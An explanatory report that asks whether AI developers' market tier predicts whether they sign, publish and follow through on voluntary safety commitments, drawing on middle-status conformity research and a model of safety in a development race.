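# Does a lab's market position predict its adoption of voluntary AI safety commitments?

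## Voluntary AI safety commitments and how labs are ranked

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises about safety practice that AI developers make when no law requires them to. Governments and industry bodies have collected several rounds of these promises since July 2023. Companies have promised, for example, to test new models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect a model's weights from theft (weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever has them can run it). In one round, they promised to stop development if they could not control a risk. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

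Not every AI developer makes voluntary safety commitments, and those that do keep them to very different degrees. The question is whether market position predicts which developers will make and keep them. Sociologists have found that in some industries, middle-status firms follow industry norms more closely than firms at the top or the bottom, and the same could be true of AI. Alternatively, the leading developers may conform most, since they have the most money and the most people watching them. Or market position may matter less than other traits, such as a company's home country or whether it releases its models openly.

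A voluntary scheme covers only the firms that join it, so if market rank predicts joining, policymakers can tell beforehand which firms the scheme will miss. If small developers stay out, the scheme still covers the most capable models, at least until those developers catch up, and policymakers can perhaps accept that gap for a while. But if the top firms gradually leave because they attract customers and recruits regardless, the scheme misses the models it was meant for, and probably only a law would cover them.

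### What each round asked for

Five rounds of voluntary commitments are relevant here. The Biden administration ran the earliest and set out its terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) followed at a summit in Seoul. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, then launched a Chinese set.

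The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is different because signing it gives a company a way to show that it complies with a law (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The latest round of commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lays out its terms, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

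| Round | Date | What signatories promised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Eight promises, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), sharing information on risks, protecting unreleased weights, marking AI-generated audio and images, and reporting what models can and cannot do | White House |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, hold back any model that would cross them, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
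| Chinese industry commitments | December 2024 | Six promises, on safety teams, testing before release, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and safety research | China AI Industry Alliance |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management | Stelling and colleagues |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee | Mascellino |

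On paper, the Seoul commitments are the strictest of the voluntary rounds. Their signatories undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The closest provision in the Chinese text is a less firm promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The Chinese signatories did promise more on data and infrastructure, and on open-source releases, where Chinese labs compete especially well. In July 2025 the Alliance's secretariat led the launch of an extended version, which added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks (汪, 2025).

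The same voluntary commitment can bind a leading company tightly but barely affect one well behind it, so a bare count of signatures is a poor measure of adoption. The July 2023 White House commitments that mention particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. If the frontier moves as new models come out, a company that never overtook the leaders could sign and have few obligations. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model that the signing company itself had produced (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The Seoul commitments returned to an industry-wide comparison and cover only models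 that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

### Signing, publishing and following through

Adoption can be split into three steps. A company signs when it publicly agrees to a set of commitments. It publishes when it releases the documents it promised, such as a safety framework or a report on a new model. It follows through when it acts on its commitments, such as by running the tests, securing the model weights and withholding a model that fails.

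Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, a year after the first companies, but researchers found little public evidence that it was fulfilling them. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's bug bounty covers its AI systems and whether it reports its models' limitations, and looked for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024. They found evidence for Apple on 13% of the indicators, the lowest score among 16 companies, which averaged 53%.

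Some of that gap is unfair to Apple, which signed about five months before the count closed, while the earliest signatories had seventeen months. Wang and colleagues also point out that only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publishing this kind of information. A company could protect its model weights perfectly and still score zero if it didn't disclose how. Because the score measures what outsiders can confirm, Apple's low score shows that its signature gave the public very little to check, but doesn't prove that Apple broke its word.

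Vague wording in published safety frameworks often makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Stelling and colleagues read 12 frameworks and found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development.

The Accord of September 2026 has barely got past signing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House announced for it on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Evidence on which companies follow through will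 not be available until 2027 at the earliest.

Signing is also a flawed measure because companies usually have to be asked to sign. Governments choose which companies to approach and tend to pick ones they have heard of, so a small developer missing from a list may have refused or may never have been asked. Few Chinese labs signed at Seoul, and their absence is more informative than most because, according to Singer, the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit.

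### Market position and status

Market position is where a developer stands among its competitors. It can be measured by model capability, revenue, number of users or company size, and these measures often produce different rankings. Status is the standing a firm's audience grants it. This audience consists of the clients, investors, regulators and potential recruits whose approval the firm needs.

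Capability and reputation tend to go together, since the firm with the best product usually ends up with the best reputation. But a reputation takes time to build and can differ between audiences. In January 2025 DeepSeek, until then a little-known Chinese start-up, released one of the best open-source models in the world, and within days it had risen far up the ranking by capability. Its reputation depended on the audience. China's premier, Li Qiang, invited its chief executive to comment on the draft of a major government report, while Singer, writing for a Washington think tank that month, treated the company's rise as a challenge for US policymakers.

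Nvidia, by contrast, is one of the industry's largest companies by revenue, but that revenue comes from chips, and it is much less prominent as a model developer.

Middle-status conformity, the hypothesis that middle-status firms follow norms most closely, concerns what a firm fears its audience will think. Nearly all the available records let observers rank AI developers by market position rather than status, so most tests of the hypothesis in this industry use market position as a proxy. Where the two have diverged, as with Nvidia, a result that seems to refute the hypothesis may only show that market position was a poor proxy for status.

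### Three tiers

The ranking used from here on has three tiers. The leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The mid-tier consists of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All other developers are outsiders, including start-ups such as Cohere and Mistral AI, as well as IBM, Apple and the Chinese labs.

Capability separates the leaders from the labs below them. At the end of 2026, the three leaders have the strongest publicly available models. They have been at the frontier since at least July 2023, when the White House's examples of frontier models included one from each of them. Amazon's Titan was also among those examples, but Amazon has since fallen behind.

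Ranking companies by total revenue would move the line between the top and middle tiers. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia each take in more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, though most of it comes from retail, cloud services, software, advertising and chips. A ranking by revenue from AI models alone would look more like the ranking by capability, but the big companies do not report that figure in a form that allows a clean comparison. The mid-tier companies all have ample money and computing power, and large models of their own that are not the best available. The line below the middle tier is less definite and depends partly on judgement about which companies compete for the same customers in front of the same audience.

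Four placements are open to dispute.

- Microsoft is one of the largest companies in the world and sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. Someone who ranks by size or by reach would call it a leader. It sits in the mid-tier because its own models are weaker.
- Nvidia supplies chips to most of the companies on the list, so it is at least as much their supplier as their rival.
- xAI, also called SpaceXAI, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it is unclear which of the two one should rank. Even accounts of the Accord differ on the name. Mascellino has Musk signing for xAI, while the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports has SpaceX among the signatories.
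- The leading Chinese labs are the hardest case. Singer judged in January 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot had models to compete with OpenAI's o1. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, ranked third in market share among Chinese companies that sell language models to businesses.

As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the leading models. On capability alone, several Chinese labs would be in the mid-tier, perhaps above Amazon or Nvidia. They count as outsiders here because their regulators and many of their clients are in China. That reason is debatable, and moving these labs to the mid-tier can change whether market position appears to predict the adoption of voluntary safety commitments.

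### When promises became legal duties

Two laws have changed what a published safety framework reveals about a company. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance, so the Act rewards companies for having a framework. California's SB 53, which became law that September, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering the models they use internally as well as those they release. Once companies have that duty, publishing a framework is no longer evidence that they chose to. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for OpenAI or Google. Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation.

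A worse problem for testing the effect of rank is that both laws select developers by size or by the risk their models pose. Big developers will therefore publish more frameworks than small ones because the law requires it, and the leaders would come out ahead even if rank had no influence on voluntary behaviour. Counts for 2025 already mix voluntary publication with preparation for the laws. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks that year. Some were probably responding to the Seoul deadline of February 2025 and others to the coming laws, but the total doesn't show how many did each.

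The clearest evidence on voluntary behaviour therefore comes from the two years between the first White House signatures, in July 2023, and the EU Code. Even then, companies could see regulation coming. The White House called its commitments "a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the signatories said they intended to keep them until regulation covered much the same ground. A company that expected a law might well sign early to have a say in it. In China, voluntary commitments are even harder to separate from regulation. Singer recounts how recommendations from the Alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company may have taken the industry ministry's backing for the 2024 commitments as pressure to sign.

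The 2026 Accord falls outside this window, but it has some value as evidence because it creates no new regulatory requirements, and its promises of an external auditor and a board committee go beyond publishing a framework. However, Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six signatories had already put several of the Accord's practices in place, so signing required less change from them than the list of promises suggests.

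## The case that mid-tier firms conform most

The best-known argument that firms in the middle conform most comes from two American sociologists, Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman. In 2001 they turned an old conjecture about people in small groups into a theory of how firms compete for customers, and tested it on Silicon Valley law firms and Wall Street analysts. The norms in those tests concerned respectable legal work and politeness about other companies' shares. These are very different from safety commitments, so at most the mechanism carries over to AI developers.

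### Why the middle has the most to lose

A company that needs a law firm first decides which firms are serious candidates, then chooses among those. *Betrayal as Market Barrier* (Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman, 2013) begins its restatement of the theory with these two stages. To pass the first stage, a firm has to look like a proper member of its category, and the audience judges that partly by whether the firm does what such firms normally do. In this theory, a norm is a practice that the audience uses as a sign of membership.

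A top firm passes the screening almost whatever it does, because its clients have known for years that it is a real corporate law firm. Corporate clients aren't going to consider a firm at the bottom, so it gains nothing by turning down unconventional work. A firm in the middle might pass, but a bad sign can get it dropped.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a curve. Suppose a place on the shortlist is worth $100 million to a firm, and breaking a norm would earn the firm $10 million.

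| Firm | Chance of making the shortlist if it keeps the norm | Chance if it breaks the norm | Expected loss from breaking it | Does breaking it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 99% | 97% | $2 million | Yes |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | $30 million | No |
| Bottom | 2% | 1% | $1 million | Yes |

A firm's expected loss is the value of being on the shortlist multiplied by the fall in its chance of being on it. That fall is small for firms at the top and bottom of the market, because the audience has mostly made up its mind about them, and large for mid-tier firms.

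By the same arithmetic, all three firms would break the norm if doing so earned $50 million, and none would if it earned half a million, so the curve would disappear in both cases. Rank should therefore make a visible difference only where a norm is moderately expensive to keep. AI safety commitments range from signing a declaration, which takes very little, to halting work on a frontier model, after which a company could lose its place at the frontier. On this reasoning, nearly every company that a government asks will sign and hardly any will halt. Differences by rank should appear in between, for instance in how much testing a company pays for or how much it discloses.

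Phillips and Zuckerman expected this curve in only "a rather narrow range of contexts". *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited* (Prato, Kypraios and colleagues, 2019) quotes that warning, then reports a group of orchestra conductors for whom the curve is upside down.

### Silicon Valley law firms

Phillips and Zuckerman's longer test covered 516 Silicon Valley law firms over the 50 years to 1996. The firms at the top and bottom of the hierarchy were the most willing to take up family law, according to Stanford GSB (2001), the business school where Zuckerman worked.

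Family law counted as deviance because American lawyers rank it low. The profession has long had a prestigious half that serves corporations and a much less prestigious half that serves individuals in trouble. In a 1995 survey of Chicago lawyers, divorce came last of 42 fields, and only 4% of respondents rated its prestige above average. Lawyers look down on it because it involves much emotion and negotiation but little law. A firm that opens a family practice while trying to win corporate clients risks looking as if it belongs to the less prestigious half.

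The researchers worked from the annual Martindale-Hubbell directories, which list law firms and their attorneys. In a companion study, *The Promotion Paradox*, Phillips (2001) used such directories to follow 512 Silicon Valley partnerships. He measured each firm's status as the share of its attorneys with degrees from six elite law schools: Yale, Harvard, Columbia, NYU, Stanford and Chicago. He chose the schools by checking where prominent lawyers, judges and politicians had trained. He entered the firm's size, age and range of practice areas separately, so a big firm did not automatically count as a prestigious one. Nobody has an equally clean measure for AI developers, whose reputation, size and technical strength are hard to separate.

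Phillips used hazard-rate models in the companion study. A hazard rate is the chance that something happens to a firm in a given period if it hasn't happened yet. These models can use every firm in the data, including those that close or never act. Researchers can test for a curve by including both status and its square. If S is a firm's status, the logarithm of the rate of deviance becomes a + bS + cS², plus terms for the firm's other traits. If middle-status firms conform most, b should be negative and c positive, so that deviance falls and then rises as status increases. The lowest point, at S = −b/2c, must also lie well inside the range of status among real firms. Otherwise the data show only a slope that flattens out.

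The two ends of the curve may have had different causes. A low-status firm may take divorce cases because that is how small law firms make a living, which doesn't require a norm to explain. A top firm may take them as a favour to divorcing executives at its corporate clients. Phillips and colleagues considered the favour explanation in a later study of Boston, but none of the lawyers they interviewed mentioned it when explaining why top firms took on family law but refused injury claims. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since favours could still be why the firms wanted family work in the first place.

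The Boston study supports the claim that top firms are secure. Fourteen of the 19 elite firms there did some family law. The sociologist Joel Podolny had argued that a high-status firm loses standing when it takes low-status work, because clients then think less of its abilities. But when the researchers asked corporate clients of top firms how they would react, they found little concern. "Weird, but I wouldn't care," said the general counsel of a health-care company. Because these were clients of high-status firms, their answers show only that top firms could take such work without losing much favor with clients. The theory also predicts that the same clients would stop considering a middle-status firm that did so, but the interviews did not test this.

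Boston's elite corporate firms also faced a limit on what work they could take. None of the 17 represented plaintiffs in personal injury cases, although the Chicago lawyers had ranked that work above divorce, at 32nd of the 42 fields. Clients objected because injury lawyers sue companies, which one general counsel described as "taking the other side". Phillips and colleagues revised the theory to say that an audience wants firms to be both able and committed to serve it, and that even the most prestigious firm can't do something that looks like a betrayal.

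This revision complicates any forecast for AI. A leading developer can presumably drop a safety practice that its customers consider irrelevant, much as a top law firm can handle divorces, but it may not be able to drop one that an important part of its audience chose it for. Business customers who mainly want the best model may hardly notice a weakened safety framework, but researchers who joined a lab because of its safety promises probably would, and some might leave.

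### Wall Street analysts

Phillips and Zuckerman's other test used a ranking of securities analysts and a database of their forecasts from 1996. Fewer than 5% of analysts' recommendations to investors that year were to sell, and 85% of analysts gave only positive or neutral opinions, according to Stanford GSB. The highest- and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to issue a "sell" rating.

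In the 1990s, an analyst who gave a share a "sell" rating took a serious risk. Analysts depended on company managers for information, and a manager might stop taking calls from an analyst who had rated the company's shares a "sell". The banks that employed analysts also wanted to win underwriting business from the same companies. Analysts could express doubt without offending anyone by downgrading a failing share to "hold" or quietly ending their coverage of it.

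Hong and Kubik found evidence of the pressure in analysts' careers. Among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make a favourable career move, such as to a high-status brokerage. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their employer had underwritten. An ambitious mid-ranked analyst therefore had a career incentive to make optimistic forecasts.

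Phillips and Zuckerman chose these two markets partly because they could rule out some confounding influences there, and finding the same pattern in two such different professions strengthens their case. But the analyst data come from a single year, so they can't show whether individual analysts became more cautious when they entered the middle of the ranking and bolder when they left it. Another possible explanation for low-ranked analysts' willingness to issue "sell" ratings is that some worked for brokerages with little underwriting business to protect, so they risked less by doing so.

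Middle-status conformity theory predicts that mid-tier firms will do what their audience expects, whether or not the expectation is a good one. The norm that the middle-ranked analysts followed, for example, was bad for investors, who would have liked to know which shares to sell. The theory therefore predicts that a mid-tier AI developer will conform to safety norms only if the people whose approval it needs care about safety. If they mostly reward fast releases and low prices, mid-tier companies should work especially hard to provide those instead.

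### Experiments on people

The conjecture began with experiments on individuals. In 1954 the psychologists Harold Kelley and Martin Shapiro put strangers into small groups, had them introduce themselves and asked them to rate one another as potential co-workers. They led each participant to believe that the others had found them either highly acceptable or unacceptable, then gave them a task that measured how much they conformed to the group. Participants who thought the group had rejected them conformed least. Among those who thought it had accepted them, some conformed readily and others resisted.

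In 1956, James Dittes and Kelley added a middle condition to that design by leading a third set of participants to believe that the group found them about average. The group then reached a decision that was clearly wrong on the available evidence. Participants at the top went along with it less than those in the middle, as the conjecture predicts. But participants at the bottom conformed more than those at the top, so the pattern was asymmetric.

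Duguid and Goncalo (2015), in *Squeezed in the Middle*, retell both experiments and conclude that together they point towards middle-status conformity, though neither shows it cleanly. Other early work had worse problems. Some was correlational, so conformists may have drifted into middle positions rather than conformed because of them. Some used leadership posts as a stand-in for status, although leaders also have power over others. In 1961 the sociologist George Homans gave a plausible explanation, that a person in the middle "aspires to a social station but fears disenfranchisement", but nobody had measured the fear. Social psychologists had largely dropped the idea by the early 1970s.

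Duguid and Goncalo set out to measure it. They studied creativity rather than conformity, on the grounds that someone who proposes a new idea has to depart from accepted solutions and risk criticism. Over five studies they found that:

- people with middle status produced less creative ideas than people with high or low status when they expected an evaluation (two studies, with different ways of assigning status and scoring creativity);
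- anxiety about losing status narrowed the attention of people in the middle and made their thinking more convergent, which means more focused on finding a single correct answer;
- power, unlike status, had a straight-line relationship with creativity, so that more powerful people were more creative;
- the threat of losing status accounted for the effect of being in the middle, both when the researchers measured the threat and when they manipulated it.

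They also point to earlier research in which people paid more and worked harder to avoid losing status than to gain it. That would explain why those in the middle avoid risks. A bold move could raise their status, but the possible loss matters more to them.

These findings come from laboratory experiments on individuals, and companies don't feel anxiety as people do. Phillips and Zuckerman's argument doesn't depend on anxiety, since a firm that only weighed gains and losses would behave the same way. But executives decide what a company promises, and they may well feel personally threatened by a loss of status.

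Duguid and Goncalo expected middle-status people to be cautious only when someone would judge their work, not when they were anonymous, and designed their first study to test this. If companies behave similarly, a mid-tier developer will conform most where its audience can see it. It will sign commitments and publish diligently, but it will have less reason to be thorough with internal tests that outsiders can't check.

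Common rankings of AI developers mix up power, meaning control over resources, and status, meaning the respect of others. Revenue and computing capacity are closer to measures of power. If power simply makes a company freer to go its own way, conformity could fall steadily from the smallest developer to the largest in a ranking by revenue, even if it would peak in the middle of a ranking by reputation.

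### Orchestras and two kinds of conformity

In 2016, Rodolphe Durand and Pierre-Antoine Kremp applied the theory to organisations again, in a study of what major US symphony orchestras played between 1879 and 1969. They distinguished two kinds of conformity that are usually treated as one. Alignment means choosing an overall programme similar to those of peer orchestras. Conventionality means giving extra weight to what the field most prizes, such as the great composers every concert-goer knows. An orchestra that plays far more Beethoven than its rivals is highly conventional but not very aligned.

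In the study, middle-status orchestras were more aligned than those of lower or higher status, and middle-status orchestra leaders made more conventional choices than their low- and high-status peers. Programming the field's most respected works lets a middle-status leader stand out without the risk of an unusual choice.

The same distinction applies to safety frameworks. A company can copy the structure of its rivals' documents, including the list of risks and much of the wording. It can also go further than its rivals on the features that safety specialists associate with a serious framework, such as outside testing or definite thresholds at which it will stop. If AI developers resemble orchestras, mid-tier frameworks should look the most like everyone else's. That finding would only weakly support the theory, because any company short of time can copy a competitor's document. Extra effort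 on the features specialists value would be harder to explain in other ways. But the orchestra study links that kind of conformity to the standing of the person in charge, so it might depend more on a company's chief executive than on its tier.

### What the theory predicts for AI labs

A bank choosing a supplier of AI models will consider OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they have the strongest models, and a gap in one company's safety framework is unlikely to rule it out. Amazon and Microsoft also want to sell the bank their own models, which are weaker. A compliance officer who is already unsure about those models might reject them for lacking a safety framework. A small start-up that the bank has never heard of will not get the contract with or without a framework.

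Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia should adopt safety commitments more fully than both the leaders above them and the outsiders below them if most of the audience thinks like this bank. Both differences must hold for the theory to be right, but only the comparison with the leaders can distinguish it from a steady rise in conformity all the way to the top, which would also put the mid-tier ahead of the outsiders. That comparison rests on only eight companies, too few to fit the kind of curve that researchers can fit to hundreds of law firms, and one unusual company can change the result.

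Changes within a single company would be more convincing evidence than differences between companies, because a company's home country and most of its culture stay the same. Amazon, for example, was closer to the frontier in 2023 than it is now. If the theory is right, Amazon should have become more careful about safety norms as it slipped, and a company rising out of the mid-tier should have become less careful. But the norms changed over the same years, so one would have to check whether Amazon became more careful relative to other companies.

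Outsiders should differ according to whom they want to impress. A start-up that hopes to sell to the same banks as Microsoft wants to be shortlisted, so it might behave like a mid-tier company even though its models are weaker. A developer that gives its models away, or sells mainly in a country whose buyers don't ask about safety frameworks, doesn't have that reason to conform. On this view, the outsiders' average could be low even if a few of them are very diligent.

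The bank example may also overstate the case for the theory, because it assumes that customers screen suppliers by their safety commitments. They may instead screen by price, data protection and reliability, and leave catastrophic risk to governments. The relevant audience for safety commitments would then be regulators, politicians and some recruits, and a mid-tier company's standing with them is not obviously less secure than a leader's. Microsoft, for example, has dealt with governments for decades and is well known to regulators.

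### Why the middle should adopt late

The theory predicts that mid-tier firms will hold back from a safety practice while it is new and hurry to adopt it once it is expected. When only one company has a safety framework, the convention is to have none, and a firm that publishes one might worry its audience. An investor might ask, for example, why a company that is already behind is promising to stop work under certain conditions. Once the audience has come to expect a framework, going without one becomes the riskier choice.

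Using the invented numbers above, adopting early on might cut the middle firm's chance of making the shortlist from 60% to 30%. Later, failing to adopt would cause the same drop. Firms at the top and bottom have little at stake in either period, so they can adopt early if they like the idea and ignore it later if they don't.

Mid-tier firms should therefore start adopting commitments last but end with the highest rate of adoption, so which firms appear to conform most depends on when one counts. An early count would show mid-tier firms behind, a count taken after the norm had settled would show them ahead, and a count at some point in between would show no difference. A researcher who looked only at the early count could reject the theory even though it predicts that early lag.

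According to Stanford GSB's account, Zuckerman's research suggests that change is most likely to come from the bottom of a hierarchy, next most likely from the top, and least likely from the middle. *Stuck in the Middle* (2018) develops this idea into a model of how innovations spread between organisations. The model has two distinct patterns, which depend on the status of the organisations that originate a practice and of those that adopt it. The origin may matter because a practice that begins with prestigious firms is relatively safe to copy, while one that begins with obscure firms may carry a stigma until a respected firm adopts it.

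Safety frameworks began near the top. The earliest to appear were these:

| Published | Company | Document | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Leader |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta version) | Leader |
| May 2024 | Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Leader |
| June 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company | AI Safety Framework | Outsider |
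| July 2024 | Magic, a US start-up that builds coding models | AGI Readiness Policy | Outsider |

The five mid-tier companies did not publish frameworks until early 2025, around the deadline set at Seoul and roughly 17 months after Anthropic. They came last, as the theory predicts. No bottom-tier company was first, but Naver and Magic published before Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which had far more staff and money to spend on such a document.

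This is weaker evidence than it looks. By March 2025 twelve companies had frameworks: the three leaders, the five mid-tier companies and four outsiders. If they had published in random order, the chance of finding no mid-tier company among the first five would have been about 1 in 38. That chance is low mostly because the three leaders went first, and they had good reason to do so regardless of how mid-tier companies behave. They had the most capable models, so they were the first to face the risks that frameworks cover. If we take the leaders' early start as given, the chance that the next two companies would both be outsiders is 1 in 6. Dozens of other outsiders published nothing, so it would be misleading to describe the bottom tier as early adopters because of two companies.

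Anthropic's place in the table is also awkward for the theory, but for a different reason. Its models were already at the frontier in 2023, but it was a young company with much less money and far fewer users than Google. Someone ranking developers by size or public recognition in September 2023 might well have put it in the middle. If so, a middle-status firm introduced the practice, although the theory implies such firms should be the least likely to do so. The theory's defenders could reply that Anthropic already had high status among the people it most wanted to impress, safety researchers and the officials who consulted them. That may be true, but the theory is difficult to refute if its defenders can choose the relevant audience after seeing the result.

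Publishing a framework in 2023 was also probably not deviance in Phillips and Zuckerman's sense. A law firm that took divorce cases risked looking like the wrong kind of firm. Anthropic's policy was unusual, but it is hard to name a customer or investor who would have rejected the company because of it. If early adoption carried no such risk, mid-tier firms had no special reason to wait, and their delay needs another explanation. They may have been busy, thought their models too weak to need a framework, or seen no point in publishing before the deadline.

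The deadline is the simplest of these explanations, since many organisations finish a task just before it is due. A company that was only meeting the deadline and one that was anxious to keep its audience's approval would both have published in February 2025, so the date can't distinguish them. The contents of their frameworks might, because a company that was merely complying would write the least that the Seoul text allowed, whereas a mid-tier company worried about its standing should go beyond that minimum and keep its framework up to date after the summit, even without a deadline.

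## The case that market leaders conform most

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published safety frameworks before any of their competitors, as one would expect if adoption simply rises with market rank. Research on voluntary codes in other industries offers several explanations for such a pattern, none of which depends on an insecure middle tier. Leaders may have more money for compliance, attract more scrutiny, lose more when the industry's reputation suffers, and gain more from shaping the rules that rivals will later face.

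### Money, scrutiny, reputation and rules

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists and computing time, and much of the cost is the same however many customers a company has, so a big company can spread it over more revenue. This is a good reason to expect little from small start-ups, but it doesn't explain why leaders would do more than the mid-tier. If money were the deciding factor, the richer mid-tier companies should have published before OpenAI and Anthropic.

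Scrutiny is a more plausible reason for market leaders to conform most. Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, sum up the argument with the proverb that a big tree attracts the woodsman's axe. Campaigners get more attention by attacking a famous company than an obscure one, so the famous company has more to gain from a visible sign of good behaviour. If this is right, leaders should do best on signing and publishing, the steps that outsiders can see. But Meta and Microsoft are at least as famous as Anthropic, so a ranking by fame would not match a ranking by capability.

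One company's accident can also damage the reputation of its whole industry. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed chemical companies in general. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

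When the public blames a whole industry, the largest company bears the largest share of the damage. It may therefore benefit from paying to improve the industry's image even if smaller companies contribute nothing. This is an old argument about collective action from the economist Mancur Olson, and King and Lenox give Du Pont as an example. They add that diversified companies have less reason to pay. General Electric made a lot of chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company.

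OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so a public backlash against AI would threaten their whole business. Amazon would still have its shops, and Nvidia would still sell some chips for other purposes. The shared-reputation argument therefore predicts strong adoption by two of the three leaders, but because they specialise in AI rather than because they lead the market. Google, the third leader, is closer to Amazon because it makes most of its money from advertising.

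Finally, a company that already follows a practice may want the law to require it of everyone. A legal requirement costs the company little extra, while its rivals have to catch up, and fixed costs burden small rivals most. Voluntary codes sometimes resemble later laws. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the US chemical industry's voluntary programme had much in common with the accident-prevention rules that Congress put into the Clean Air Act. But the industry was developing its programme around the time Congress was debating the law, so the resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom.

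Companies may also adopt a code for the opposite reason, to persuade legislators that they don't need to act. Contreras and colleagues write that banks prefer voluntary codes partly because a bank can weigh costs against benefits before joining and members can revise the code easily. Both motives are probably strongest among market leaders, because legislators pay attention to what leaders do. However, a company that hopes to prevent a law has less reason to keep its promise once the law is no longer a threat, and a company's signature alone doesn't show which motive it had.

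### A race in which the strongest team is the safest

A company that is well ahead of its competitors can also slow down for safety and still win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this idea, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).

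Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

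Suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In it, all teams set their safety level by the same rule, s(x), and the most capable team wins. A team with capability x therefore wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that the other n − 1 teams are all weaker.

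Now suppose the team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects:

- **Extra risk.** In the races it would have won anyway, its AI is slightly more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.
- **Extra wins.** It now beats some rivals that are slightly more capable. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′)μⁿ⁻¹], where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Each extra win is worth se, because the team gets s on average from winning and s(1 − e) from letting a nearly identical rival win.

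In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal. Cancelling the common terms leaves se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). If safety rises in a straight line with capability, so that s = kx, then ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, and solving for k gives the result:

s = x / (ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 3, so each team's safety level is a third of its capability. Three of the five teams might look like this:

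| Capability (x) | Safety (s) | Score (x − s) | Chance of disaster if this team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 93% |

The strongest team takes nine times as many precautions as the weakest and still beats it. A weak team wins so rarely that its precautions hardly ever matter, so it loses very little by taking risks. A strong team expects to win, so it will probably have to face the consequences of any risk it takes.

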